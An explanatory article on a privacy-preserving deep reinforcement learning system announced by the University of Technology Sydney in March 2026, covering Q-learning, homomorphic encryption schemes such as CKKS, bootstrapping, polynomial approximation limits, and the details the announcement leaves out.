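# Reinforcement learning on fully encrypted data: the system announced by the University of Technology Sydney in March 2026

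## Background: learning by reward and calculating on encrypted data

Reinforcement learning on encrypted data lets a party train a decision-making program without being able to read the training data. In March 2026 the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) announced a system that does this by combining two techniques with separate histories. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Homomorphic encryption (HE) allows calculations on data while it remains encrypted.

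### Reinforcement learning

The agent is the program that learns and makes decisions, and the environment is everything it interacts with. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) reduces their interaction to three signals. At each time step, the agent receives the state, a description of the environment at that moment, and chooses an action. One step later, the environment returns the next state and a reward, which is always a single number. RL differs from supervised learning, where every training example includes the right answer, because the agent isn't told which actions are correct.

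One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The agent chooses the robot's actions based on the battery level, which is either high or low. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also go back and recharge. Each can counts as a reward of 1. If the battery runs out during a search, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. Searching on a low battery may therefore bring an immediate reward but a larger penalty later, and the agent has to take both into account.

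A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its action in each state. It can be a fixed choice (on a low battery, recharge) or a set of probabilities. Comparing policies requires a measure of reward over the long run, and the usual one is the discounted return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 at the next step, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 the step after that. An endless series of these rewards adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so even a task that never ends has a finite return. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts.

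The action value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. If the agent knew the action values for the best policy, it could choose the action with the highest value in each state. It does not know these values at the start, so it must estimate them from experience.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, makes these estimates with a table that has one entry for each pair of state and action. After every step the agent corrects a single entry:

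new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

In this rule, s′ is the next state, the maximum is the table's highest entry for that state, and α (alpha) is the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes an entry.

Suppose the can robot's table gives a value of 2 for searching on a low battery and 3 for recharging. The robot searches, finds one can and still has a low battery. The reward is 1 and the best next value is 3, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the new estimate for searching is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. This is 1.7 above the old entry. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent closes a tenth of that gap, and the entry becomes 2 + 0.1 × 1.7 = 2.17. If the battery had run out instead, with a reward of −3 and the same best next value, the entry would have fallen to 1.77. A single outcome is weak evidence when chance plays a part, so a small learning rate lets the entry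 settle towards an average over many attempts.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the entries converge with probability 1 to the action values of the best policy. The proof requires bounded rewards, learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace, and infinitely many trials of every action in every state. An agent that always took the action with the highest entry would violate the last condition, so in practice agents sometimes take a random action. The proof applies only when the values are stored in a table, and Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly when they are represented another way.

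### Neural networks, gradients and optimisers

The can robot's table has only five entries, but a table doesn't work when the state is a camera image or a long list of sensor readings, because almost no state occurs twice. Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) replaces the table with a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The network calculates action values from whatever state it receives.

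In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih and colleagues trained such a network, the Deep Q-Network (DQN), on video games from the 1980s. It used only the screen pixels and the score. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on RL and games, notes that the same design and training procedure were used for every game, but a network trained on one game could not play another well.

A network has no single entry to overwrite, so training starts from a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the target, such as the 3.7 above. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, that give the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. The optimiser is the rule that turns the gradient into new parameters. The simplest, gradient descent, multiplies each slope by a learning rate and subtracts the result from the corresponding parameter.

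A network with one parameter shows the effect. Let the output be w × x, where x describes the state and w is the parameter. With w = 1 and x = 2, the output is 2, and the target is again 3.7. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope is −(3.7 − 2) × 2 = −3.4. A learning rate of 0.025 raises w to 1.085 and the output to 2.17, the same correction as in the table. The update also changes the output for other states. Where x is 4, the output rises from 4 to 4.34, though the agent never visited that state. This allows a network to produce estimates for states the agent has not visited, but it also means that DRL does not meet the conditions of Watkins and Dayan's proof.

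Training a real network involves repeating this calculation for all its parameters at once, over many updates. Mnih and colleagues based each update on a small batch of past steps drawn at random from a store of the agent's experience. Most current optimisers do more than subtract a fixed fraction of the slope. For example, the widely used Adam optimiser scales each parameter's step using a running record of its past gradients.

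DQN is a value-based method, since the network estimates values and the policy follows from them. *SPOTting the Future* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of DRL agents, also lists policy-based methods, in which the network chooses the action directly, and actor-critic methods, which combine one network that chooses the action with another that estimates values.

### Encryption that allows calculation

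Encryption turns plaintext, which is data in readable form, into ciphertext, and decryption turns it back. Both need a key. A symmetric scheme uses one secret key for both, while a public-key scheme lets anyone encrypt with a public key but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt. Gentry (2010) explains in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* why a good public-key scheme needs randomness, so that the same plaintext has many possible ciphertexts. Without it, an attacker could encrypt a guess and check whether the result matched the ciphertext.

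Standard schemes such as AES and RSA protect data in storage and in transit but, as IBM Research's *Fully Homomorphic Encryption* points out, not during processing. *On Data Banks and Privacy Homomorphisms* (Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos, 1978) gives the example of a small loan company that keeps its records on a rented computer and does not trust the programmers there. The company can store its records encrypted, but it also wants to know the size of its average loan and how many loans exceed $5,000. The rented computer cannot work that out from ordinary ciphertexts, so the company must either fetch the records and do the sums at its own office or let someone else decrypt them.

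Homomorphic encryption removes the need to choose. Its defining property is that anyone can take ciphertexts and, without the secret key, calculate a new ciphertext that decrypts to the result of the same calculation on the plaintexts. For a function f and two plaintexts m₁ and m₂:

Decrypt(Evaluate(f, Encrypt(m₁), Encrypt(m₂))) = f(m₁, m₂)

Gentry demonstrates the property with a scheme that uses only whole numbers and encrypts one bit at a time. The secret key is an odd number, here 101. To encrypt a 1, the user takes a small odd number and adds a random multiple of 101; to encrypt a 0, a small even number. So 1 might become 5 + 7 × 101 = 712, and 0 might become 4 + 3 × 101 = 307. A server that has only these two ciphertexts adds them and gets 1,019. The user, who knows the key, finds that 1,019 lies 9 above the nearest multiple of 101. Nine is odd, so the answer is 1, which is the sum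 of 1 and 0. Multiplication works as well: 712 × 307 = 218,584, which lies 20 above a multiple of 101, and an even distance means 0, the product of 1 and 0. (A usable key would have to be thousands of bits long.)

The small numbers 5 and 4 are the noise in the ciphertexts. Adding the ciphertexts raised the noise to 9, and multiplying them raised it to 20. If the server multiplies by 712 once more, the noise reaches 100, and the result lies 1 below the next multiple of 101. Because that distance is odd, the user decrypts the result as 1 instead of the correct 0. Noise therefore limits how long a calculation can run, and the kinds of homomorphic encryption differ in how much calculation they allow.

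A partially homomorphic scheme supports only one operation. RSA without padding, for example, supports multiplication but not addition. It encrypts x by raising it to a power e, and since xᵉ × yᵉ = (xy)ᵉ, multiplying two ciphertexts gives the ciphertext of the product. Leveled homomorphic encryption supports both addition and multiplication, but the user must fix in advance the multiplicative depth, which is the largest number of multiplications that can be done one after another. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) supports both operations for calculations of any length.

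Addition and multiplication are enough for any computation. If x and y are bits, then xy is "x and y", 1 − x is "not x", and 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) is "x or y". Every program can be broken down into steps of these three types. Gentry's definition of FHE also requires that decrypting the result take no more work than decrypting a fresh ciphertext. Otherwise a server could return the ciphertexts unchanged, with instructions attached, and leave the whole calculation to the user.

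In *Encrypted Value Iteration and Temporal Difference Learning over Leveled Homomorphic Encryption*, Suh and Tanaka chose leveled encryption for RL because it is more flexible than partial encryption and takes less computation than FHE. Programmers often run FHE schemes in leveled mode, so a system labeled "FHE" may still be limited in how long a calculation it can carry out.

The idea of homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data, is nearly as old as RSA. In 1978 Rivest and colleagues named such encryption functions "privacy homomorphisms" and offered several samples, mainly to make it plausible that useful ones existed. Rivest agreed in the published discussion that an attacker who knew some of the data might break any of the samples. The paper also pointed out that, under any such scheme, a server that can encrypt numbers of its choice and see which of two encrypted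 values is larger can find any value by repeatedly halving the range. Brickell and Yacobi later broke four of the proposals in *On Privacy Homomorphisms*, two from ciphertexts alone and two with the help of some known plaintexts. For three decades cryptographers had schemes for one operation, or for many additions and a single multiplication, but nobody knew whether a fully homomorphic scheme was possible. Craig Gentry showed in 2009 that it was. He began with a scheme that tolerated a limited amount of calculation and simplified its decryption until the scheme could perform it on encrypted data. Running decryption this way, called bootstrapping, refreshes a ciphertext so that calculation can continue. More efficient schemes followed, among them CKKS, which suits the approximate arithmetic of machine learning.

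### Why an agent's trainer sees the data

Suh and Tanaka note that DRL often runs on a third party's server because training a deep network takes a lot of computing power. That server normally receives every state and reward, since the update rule uses both. With a method like DQN, the server also keeps them in a replay buffer, from which it draws training batches.

How much this reveals depends on the task. Sutton and Barto describe an agent that sets the temperature and stirring rate of a bioreactor, a vat in which bacteria produce a useful chemical. The state consists of sensor readings, the ingredients in the vat and the target chemical, and the reward is the rate of production. A company that had an outside firm train this agent would hand over its recipe, process settings and yields. UTS makes the same point about personal and financial information. Ordinary encryption would protect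 the readings on their way to the firm, but the firm would have to decrypt them before it could use them to update the agent.

With homomorphic encryption the firm could, in principle, calculate the updates on ciphertexts. In the overview *Private AI*, Lauter (2021), a cryptographer who later took part in the UTS project, distinguishes private prediction from private training and credits the 2016 CryptoNets paper with the first neural-network predictions on homomorphically encrypted data. Prediction sends data once through a network whose parameters stay fixed. Training is harder because every update changes the parameters, and the next update has to start from the encrypted result. In RL, the next state also depends on the action the agent has just chosen, so the encrypted action has to go back to the user, who decrypts it, applies it and encrypts the state that follows.

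## What UTS announced and how the system works

In the system that UTS announced in March 2026, an outside party trains a DRL agent on a user's encrypted data and sends back encrypted decisions. UTS calls it the world's first DRL system to use FHE. The university presents an Adam optimiser that works on encrypted data as the main technical innovation, and reports performance "within 10% accuracy" of unencrypted methods. Its statement is a short news item for general readers, and the technical paper is published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. This account is based on the statement and the authors' websites.

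### The team and the dates

Three of the article's five authors work at UTS. Hoang Dinh (who publishes as Dinh Thai Hoang) and Diep N. Nguyen are associate professors, and Chi-Hieu Nguyen is a PhD student they supervise. Their background is in communication networks. Chi-Hieu Nguyen's CV lists a post in a UTS laboratory for 5G and 6G wireless communications and a thesis on private machine learning in 6G networks.

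The two outside partners specialize in homomorphic encryption. Kristin Lauter directs research at Meta's North American AI laboratories. She is a mathematician who joined the company in 2021 after 22 years at Microsoft Research, according to Meta AI's profile *Kristin E. Lauter*. Miran Kim is an associate professor at Hanyang University in Korea. Her publication list includes the 2017 paper that introduced CKKS, a scheme named after Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song, and a 2018 paper on bootstrapping for it. In 2016 she also co-wrote a paper on encrypting the controller of a physical system with FHE, a problem close to the one UTS describes. Lauter supervised Kim's internship at Microsoft Research in 2015, and they have since published together on encrypted genome analysis and encrypted neural networks.

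UTS credits the Australia Vietnam Strategic Technologies Centre with bringing the partners together. UTS leads the centre, which is in Hanoi, with support from the Australian and Vietnamese governments (*Phase II of Australia Vietnam Strategic Technologies Centre*, UTS, 2026). The centre's partners are the telecoms company Nokia and a Vietnamese institute of posts and telecommunications. UTS's *Australia and Vietnam partner drive innovation strategic technologies* (2025) names Diep N. Nguyen as the centre's director. Encrypted learning is a small part of the centre's work. When the two countries' leaders announced the centre's second phase in August 2026, they said the initial focus would be 5G and related technologies. The March statement does not give the project's funding or specify which parts of the work Meta and Hanyang contributed.

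The journal accepted the article at least two months before UTS announced the system. Chi-Hieu Nguyen's website and Dinh's page *Machine Learning on Encrypted Data* list it as "accepted 2025", and Kim lists it among her 2025 publications. UTS probably released its statement on 18 March 2026, the date of El.kz's report *Researchers in Australia unveil privacy-preserving AI that learns on encrypted data* (2026), which cites the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

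The authors' pages also differ slightly on the title. Chi-Hieu Nguyen's website has "Empowering AI with Homomorphic Encryption for Secure Deep Reinforcement Learning". The CV and Dinh's page have "Empowering AI with Privacy: Homomorphic Encryption for…", and Kim's publication list has "with Privacy through Homomorphic Encryption". The authors and journal are the same each time, so these are versions of one article's title.

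### The workflow, step by step

UTS describes the workflow in four sentences and a diagram. A user has the private data and the system that needs controlling, and an outside party runs the agent on its computers.

Home heating is one example, though it does not come from UTS. Suppose a family hires a firm to train an agent that will run its heat pump cheaply. Every 15 minutes a controller in the house records the indoor and outdoor temperatures, the price of electricity and whether anyone is home. These readings are the state. The agent can set the heat pump to off, low or high. The reward is the negative of the electricity cost, minus a penalty if the rooms are too cold. A firm that could read this data would learn when the house is usually empty.

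First, the user encrypts "all system information" before sharing it with the agent. UTS does not define this phrase, but it presumably covers the rewards as well as the states, since the agent needs both to learn. The family's controller would encrypt its four readings and the latest reward, and send the firm only the ciphertexts.

UTS says the agent then learns directly from the encrypted data, without access to the original information. In the example, the firm's computers would run the network on the family's ciphertexts and calculate new parameters. Those parameters would also be encrypted, so the firm would store a trained network that it could not read. UTS does not mention the parameters in its statement or specify who receives the network when training ends.

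The agent's decision is encrypted too, so the firm would send the family a ciphertext without knowing whether it meant off, low or high. UTS does not specify whether this ciphertext contains one chosen action or a score for every possible action, from which the family would pick the best. Choosing the action would require more computation from the firm, because it would have to compare the three encrypted scores to find the highest, and homomorphic encryption directly supports only addition and multiplication.

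Finally, the user decrypts the decision and applies it locally. The family's controller might decrypt "low" and set the heat pump to that level. Fifteen minutes later the house is half a degree warmer and the electricity has cost 12 cents, so the reward is −0.12. The controller encrypts the reward and the new readings, and the next round begins.

In its statement, UTS does not say who holds the secret key, but the workflow requires that only the user has it. The user needs the key to decrypt the decisions, and the outside party could decrypt the data if it had the key. UTS also does not specify whether the user encrypts with the same key or with a separate public key.

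The rounds continue until the system "achieves the desired performance". UTS does not say who decides when it has. If the rewards are encrypted, the firm cannot tell from them whether the agent is improving, so the family would have to decide. It can check its own electricity bills and room temperatures.

### What the statement leaves out

The workflow shows how data moves between the parties, but the statement gives few details that would help a reader judge how practical the system is. It omits:

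- The encryption scheme. UTS refers only to FHE, which is a family of schemes. The statement also does not specify whether the system used bootstrapping or ran in leveled mode.
- The test tasks. UTS writes of "complex environments" but does not name any. An agent might have to handle four numbers, as in the heating example, or the thousands of pixels in an Atari game.
- The size of the network. Each additional layer adds further multiplications, one after another, to every pass through the network.
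- The running time and the hardware. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether a decision takes a second or an hour, or what it costs.
- The security settings. These determine how much work an attacker would need to break the encryption, and they also affect its speed.

UTS also does not identify the type of DRL in the statement. The agent could use a value-based method, such as DQN, or a policy-based or actor-critic method. UTS mentions self-driving cars and generative AI as technologies that already use DRL, not as tests of the encrypted system.

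Press reports did not fill these gaps. Drastic News' *UTS researchers report privacy-preserving AI breakthrough using fully homomorphic encryption* repeats the workflow, the optimiser and the 10% figure, and attributes them to UTS. El.kz leaves out the 10% figure. It also presents self-driving cars and generative AI as areas where the new system could transform data privacy, whereas UTS had listed them as existing uses of DRL. Neither report quotes a researcher from outside the team.

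### The team's earlier work on encrypted training

The UTS researchers had already trained neural networks on encrypted data, and two of their 2024 papers give many of the kinds of detail missing from the statement. Both papers concern supervised learning, so their settings and results cannot be assumed to apply to the DRL system. They show what the group could do shortly before that system.

The earlier paper, *Homomorphic Encryption-Enabled Federated Learning…* (Manh, Nguyen and colleagues, July 2024), is about detecting attacks on networks of connected vehicles. A car's computer may be too weak to train on all the data it collects, so in the paper's design each car trains a neural network on most of its data, encrypts the rest with CKKS and uploads it. A server trains another neural network on the uploaded ciphertexts, averages the encrypted parameters of all the neural networks, and returns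 the result for the cars to decrypt.

The researchers simulated this with two or three vehicles, each uploading 10% or 20% of its data. With two vehicles and a 10% upload, the network classified 91.17% of the test records correctly, compared with 91.73% when the uploaded data was not encrypted. Encryption reduced accuracy by 0.56 to 0.88 percentage points across the four combinations, so the largest loss was slightly above the "less than 0.8%" stated in the paper's abstract. Because the cars still did most of the training on plaintext, these results are weak evidence about training on ciphertexts alone.

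The December paper, *Privacy-Preserving Cyberattack Detection in Blockchain-Based IoT Systems Using AI and Homomorphic Encryption* (Manh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), is a stronger test because the server trained only on encrypted data. The researchers used 10,000 records of network traffic, divided equally between normal traffic and four kinds of attack. They encrypted 8,000 for training and kept 2,000 for testing. The network had 21 inputs, two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, and five outputs, for a total of 1,317 parameters, while modern networks often have millions or billions.

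Much of the paper describes how to arrange the data so that the server needs fewer operations. A CKKS ciphertext can hold many numbers, and one operation acts on all of them at once. Here each ciphertext held 1,024 numbers, enough for a 32-by-32 grid of weights, the parameters that multiply a layer's inputs. The data owner pads a record of 21 numbers with zeros to make 32, then copies it 32 times to fill another ciphertext. Multiplying the two ciphertexts multiplies every weight by its matching input, and the server then adds up each row to get the layer's outputs. The outputs are arranged differently from the inputs, so the researchers packed the next layer's weights by column to match.

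The network trained on encrypted data reached 91.45% accuracy, slightly below the 91.487% from the same training on plaintext. Encrypted training was slow for such a small network, taking 52.75 hours on one workstation and 21.64 hours when five shared the work.

The researchers could divide the training records among five machines, but each machine had to bootstrap its own full copy of the network, so five machines were only about 2.4 times as fast as one. A single update took one machine 98.65 seconds, including about 27 seconds to bootstrap the network's parameters. The same update took five machines 39.03 seconds, of which bootstrapping still took about 25.

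After training, the data owners could decrypt the network and run it on ordinary traffic at normal speed. The researchers also tested it on encrypted traffic, where a batch of 400 records took about two and a half to five minutes, depending on the machine. UTS does not give the corresponding figure for a DRL system, which would be the time the user waits for each encrypted decision.

Chi-Hieu Nguyen has also entered programming competitions on FHERMA, a platform run by the company Fair Math, the OpenFHE software project and IBM Research. The CV lists several first places, including one for a program that sorts 128 encrypted numbers in under 40 seconds, 2.6 times as fast as the runner-up. Sorting consists mostly of comparisons, so the time gives some idea of how slow comparisons are on encrypted data, even in a winning program.

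The 2024 systems differ from the announced one in two main ways. Their training data was complete before training began, so the server never had to wait for more. In the UTS workflow, a DRL agent receives new data only after the user decrypts and applies its decisions. The earlier systems also used a simple form of gradient descent, whose update needs only multiplication and subtraction. CKKS supports both operations directly, but the standard Adam optimiser also needs a square root and a division.

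## Which calculations encryption allows, and what they cost

Square roots and divisions are hard to compute under CKKS, the scheme researchers use most for learning on encrypted real numbers such as temperatures, rewards and network parameters. UTS does not name the scheme its system uses, but CKKS would be a natural choice given the team's earlier work.

### From numbers to ciphertexts

CKKS calculates with whole numbers. To encode a real number, the user multiplies it by a large scaling factor, Δ (delta), and rounds the result. With Δ = 1,000, a reading of 1.5 becomes 1,500. Practical systems use much larger factors to keep more digits. *Orion* (Ebel, Garimella and Reagen, 2023), a paper on software that converts neural networks to run on encrypted data, uses about 2⁴⁰, roughly a trillion.

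The user encodes many numbers at once. A version of the Fourier transform turns a list of numbers into one polynomial, represented by a list of N coefficients, which the user scales and rounds. Each original number occupies a "slot", and adding or multiplying two of these polynomials adds or multiplies the numbers in matching slots. N is usually between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁷, and there are N/2 slots, so at N = 2¹⁵ one ciphertext can hold 16,384 numbers. The family in the home heating example, with four readings and a reward, would fill only five slots.

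Encryption hides the encoded polynomial m with a secret polynomial s. The ciphertext is a pair of polynomials, b and a, that satisfy:

b + a × s = m + e (mod Q)

Here a is random and e is small random noise. The modulus, Q, is a very large whole number at which the arithmetic wraps round, as hours do at 12 on a clock. The user knows s and decrypts by calculating the left-hand side. An attacker who knew some of the plaintexts could find s by solving linear equations if there were no noise, but Boddeti notes in the lecture slides *Encrypted Machine Learning* that no efficient method is known when noise is added, even for a quantum computer.

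CKKS decryption returns m + e, the message plus some noise. *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers*, the 2017 paper by Cheon, Kim and colleagues that introduced CKKS, treats the noise as one more rounding error. It affects only the last digits, where a sensor reading is unreliable anyway. As the noise grows, the answer gradually becomes less precise, whereas in Gentry's one-bit scheme too much noise turned a 0 into a 1.

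### Multiplication and rescaling

To add two ciphertexts, the server adds their polynomials. The scale stays at Δ, and the noise in the result is the sum of the two noises. Multiplication is more complicated, because the product of two ciphertexts has three parts instead of two:

(b₁ + a₁s)(b₂ + a₂s) = b₁b₂ + (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)s + a₁a₂s²

Decrypting this would require s² as well as s. The user therefore gives the server an evaluation key, which is s² encrypted under s. The server can use this key to fold the third part into the other two, but not to decrypt anything. This step, called key switching, is slow. The server can skip it when multiplying a ciphertext by an unencrypted number, as it often does when it makes predictions with a network whose parameters it can read. In training on encrypted data, the parameters become encrypted too, so more of the multiplications require key switching.

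Multiplication also changes the scale. With Δ = 1,000, 1.5 × 2 is computed as 1,500 × 2,000 = 3,000,000, which represents 3 at a scale of Δ². Ten successive squarings would raise the scale to Δ¹⁰²⁴, a number with more than 3,000 digits. To prevent this, the server rescales after each multiplication by dividing the ciphertext by Δ. The 3,000,000 becomes 3,000, which represents 3 at the original scale.

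Rescaling also divides the modulus by Δ, so the modulus eventually becomes too small to hold another product. A ciphertext's level is the number of rescalings it has left, and each multiplication uses one level.

### Levels and multiplicative depth

Calculating x⁴ for x = 1.5 shows how the levels run out. Suppose Δ is 1,000 and the modulus starts at 10¹¹, enough for two levels. Encryption adds a noise of 1 to the encoded value, making it 1,501. The server squares this to get x², then squares again to get x⁴.

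| | After multiplying | After rescaling | Modulus | Levels left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | – | 1,501 | 10¹¹ | 2 |
| x² | 2,253,001 | 2,253 | 10⁸ | 1 |
| x⁴ | 5,076,009 | 5,076 | 10⁵ | 0 |

The user decrypts the result, 5,076, and divides by Δ to get 5.076. The exact answer is 5.0625. The error has grown about fourfold, from 0.07% to 0.27%, as it would for any slightly wrong number raised to the fourth power. Cheon and colleagues proved that their scheme loses at most one more bit of precision than ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

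The server cannot go on to x⁸. Squaring 5,076 gives 25,765,776, but the modulus is now only 100,000, so the arithmetic keeps only the remainder, 65,776, and loses the leading digits the user needs.

The number of successive multiplications depends on their order. Multiplying x × x × x × x one factor at a time takes three, while squaring twice takes two, so x⁴ has a multiplicative depth of 2. Each squaring doubles the exponent, so ten squarings reach x¹⁰²⁴. A polynomial of degree 1,000 with a term for every power of x also has a depth of about ten. The server can calculate x³ and x⁴ in parallel from x and x², then x⁵ to x⁸ from those four powers, and so on. This takes about a thousand multiplications, but only about ten have to follow one another.

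A user can start with more levels, but every operation then becomes slower. More levels need a larger modulus, and a larger modulus makes the encryption easier to break unless N also grows. When Cheon and colleagues tested their scheme, x¹⁶ used four levels and took 0.43 seconds, while x¹⁰²⁴ used ten levels and took 8.53 seconds. The longer calculation had two and a half times as many squarings but took about 20 times as long. Its modulus had 440 bits instead of 150, and N was four times as large. (The larger ciphertexts also had four times as many slots.)

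### Bootstrapping

When a ciphertext has no levels left, bootstrapping can restore some by running part of the decryption on encrypted data. In the example, the server has a ciphertext that encrypts 5,076 with a modulus of 100,000. It first treats this ciphertext as if the modulus were large. The arithmetic then no longer wraps round at 100,000, so the ciphertext represents 5,076 plus an unknown multiple of 100,000, such as 305,076. The server must then remove that multiple without seeing it.

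Addition and multiplication cannot produce a remainder directly, so conventional methods approximate it with a high-degree polynomial. The polynomial usually imitates a sine wave, which repeats at regular intervals as a remainder does and is almost straight near zero. Evaluating it is itself a deep calculation, and Ebel and colleagues report that bootstrapping typically uses 13 to 15 levels. If the encryption settings allow 24 levels and bootstrapping takes 14, the refreshed ciphertext has ten left, the number Orion works with.

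Bootstrapping does not restore lost precision. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation…* (2026), which describes running a language model under CKKS, notes that each bootstrapping operation adds some approximation error.

Bootstrapping is also slow. *TUTTI* (Köstler and Guimarães, 2026) puts conventional CKKS bootstrapping of 32,768 numbers at about nine seconds on one processor core and 1.09 seconds on 32 cores, only about eight times faster. The paper's own method refreshes 4,096 numbers in 46 to 83 milliseconds on 192 threads and restores between one and nine levels. A deep network needs many refreshes, so they can take up most of the running time. *Recent advances of privacy-preserving machine learning based on (Fully) Homomorphic Encryption* (Hong, 2024) cites a 110-layer image-recognition network that took about 13,000 seconds to process one encrypted picture, with 75% of that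 time spent on bootstrapping.

### Why only polynomials

A server that can only add and multiply can compute only polynomials. Starting from x, it can add 2 to get x + 2, then multiply by x to get x² + 2x, but no number of such steps will produce exactly 1/x, √x or the absolute value of x. It also cannot apply a rule such as "if x is negative, return 0", because it cannot determine whether x is negative.

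Addition and multiplication are enough for any computation when data is encrypted bit by bit. CKKS instead encrypts each real number as a whole, so the server has no direct access to its bits.

Other schemes encrypt bits or small integers and are better at computing functions that are not polynomials. In one that Hong describes, CGGI, the server can compute such functions by applying a look-up table while it bootstraps. But these schemes are inefficient at the additions and multiplications that make up most of a neural network. Some systems therefore convert ciphertexts from one scheme to another as needed. One of them, Pegasus, takes a second or two for a division or a comparison, but it is efficient only at a precision below 8 bits.

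### Approximation on a fixed interval

Many neural networks apply ReLU between their layers, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Without some non-linear function between them, the layers would be equivalent to a single layer. ReLU has a sharp corner at 0, so no polynomial can match it exactly. CryptoNets squares the numbers instead, but the network had to be trained with squaring from the start.

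The alternative is to approximate the function. The designer chooses an interval that should contain every input, such as −1 to 1, and looks for a polynomial that stays close to the function there. A common choice is the minimax polynomial, which has the smallest worst-case error on the interval among all polynomials up to a given degree. For ReLU on the interval from −1 to 1, the minimax polynomial of degree 2 is:

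p(x) = x²/2 + x/2 + 1/16

Inside the interval, the polynomial's error is at most 1/16. For an input of 0.5, it gives 0.4375 instead of 0.5. Outside the interval, the x² term makes the error grow quickly. For an input of 10, the polynomial gives about 55 instead of 10, and for −10 it gives about 45 instead of 0.

A higher degree improves the fit inside the interval but can make the errors outside it far larger. In *Degree-Constrained Interval Optimization for Minimax Polynomial Approximation in Homomorphic Encryption*, Woo, Ryu and Kim (2026) describe a degree-14 polynomial for ReLU on the same interval that is wrong by about 4,090 at 1.5, just outside the interval. Widening the interval makes inputs less likely to fall outside it but increases the error inside it. For ReLU, they prove that the worst-case error grows in proportion to the interval's width. Reducing the error again requires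 a higher degree and therefore more multiplications.

Division has the same weakness. Cheon and colleagues calculate 1/x by setting y = 1 − x and multiplying a few simple factors:

1/x ≈ (1 + y)(1 + y²)(1 + y⁴)…

For x = 0.8, y is 0.2 and the first three factors give 1.2 × 1.04 × 1.0016 = 1.249997, close to the correct 1.25. The method used five levels in the test and assumes that x lies between 0.5 and 1.5. For x = 3, which is outside that range, y is −2 and the three factors give −1 × 5 × 17 = −85 instead of 0.333. A fourth factor makes it −21,845, so adding factors here increases the error.

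### When a value leaves the interval

One bad approximation can cause others, because each layer's output is the next layer's input. *Privacy-Preserving Convolutional Neural Networks using Low-Degree Polynomial Approximations and Structural Optimizations* (2025) calls values that drift out of range on their way through a network "escaping activations". In training, the error can also carry over from one update to the next. A wildly wrong value produces a wrong gradient and therefore bad parameters, which may push the next values even further out of range.

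Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* that a server working with ciphertexts cannot notice this and widen the interval, as a programmer working with plaintext would. In one of their tests on images of handwritten digits, they approximated the square root with a polynomial that covered inputs from 0 to 10, and training diverged after ten iterations.

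To keep values in range during prediction, Orion first runs the entire training dataset through the network in plaintext, records the largest values in each layer and adds multiplications that scale the values accordingly. An outside party that trains on encrypted data can't do this because it has no plaintext. In RL, the user could at least supply a limit for the action values. If no reward exceeds 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, no true action value exceeds 10. However, the network's estimates can overshoot the true values while it is still learning.

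Another remedy is to clip large values before they reach the approximation. Clipping is not a polynomial operation either, so Woo and colleagues approximate it with polynomials that work over a wider but still limited range. This reduces a huge error to a moderate one but requires extra multiplications.

Zhou and colleagues found a way to choose the interval in advance. They added a penalty to the loss that keeps the parameters small, and proved a limit on how large the inputs to the approximation can become. Their proof covers only smooth, convex problems, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, and does not extend to neural networks in general.

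The penalty also let them drop gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient whose overall size exceeds a threshold. Clipping is routine in the kind of private training they studied, but it needs a comparison, a square root and a division. Dropping it reduced the multiplicative depth of each update from 24 to 9 and made training at least three times as fast.

### Comparisons and the best action

Comparing two encrypted numbers means finding the sign of their difference. The sign function jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so it is even harder to approximate than ReLU. Programmers usually apply several polynomials in a row, each pushing its input closer to −1 or 1. A simple one is (3x − x³)/2, which turns 0.5 into 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98 when applied three times.

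Close scores take much longer to compare. Suppose an agent's network gives "low" a score of 3.0 and "high" a score of 2.9, and the scores can differ by up to 10. The server has to divide the difference by 10 to bring it between −1 and 1, which leaves 0.01. After three rounds, the value has grown only to 0.034, still far from 1. A designer who wants a clear result for close scores has to use more rounds or higher-degree polynomials.

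With a good approximation of the sign, the other functions follow:

ReLU(x) = x × (1 + sign(x))/2

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

Ebel and colleagues build the sign function from polynomials of degree 15, 15 and 27, which use 4, 4 and 5 levels. Multiplying by x takes one more, so a single ReLU uses 14 levels, but a refreshed ciphertext in Orion has only ten. They also tested SiLU, a smoother function similar to ReLU, which uses seven levels. In a 20-layer image network, replacing ReLU with SiLU cut the number of bootstraps from 37 to 19 and halved the running time. Across their tests, it lowered accuracy by 2.1% on average.

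An agent with 16 possible actions can find the highest score in four rounds, as in a knockout tournament. Each round uses 14 levels, so finding one maximum uses 56. A near tie has little effect on the maximum. In the example above, the three rounds would give about 2.95 instead of 3.0. A near tie matters more when choosing an action, because the server needs a clear yes or no for each one. The same three rounds would give "low" a weight of 52% and "high" 48%, which a heat pump could not use as an instruction.

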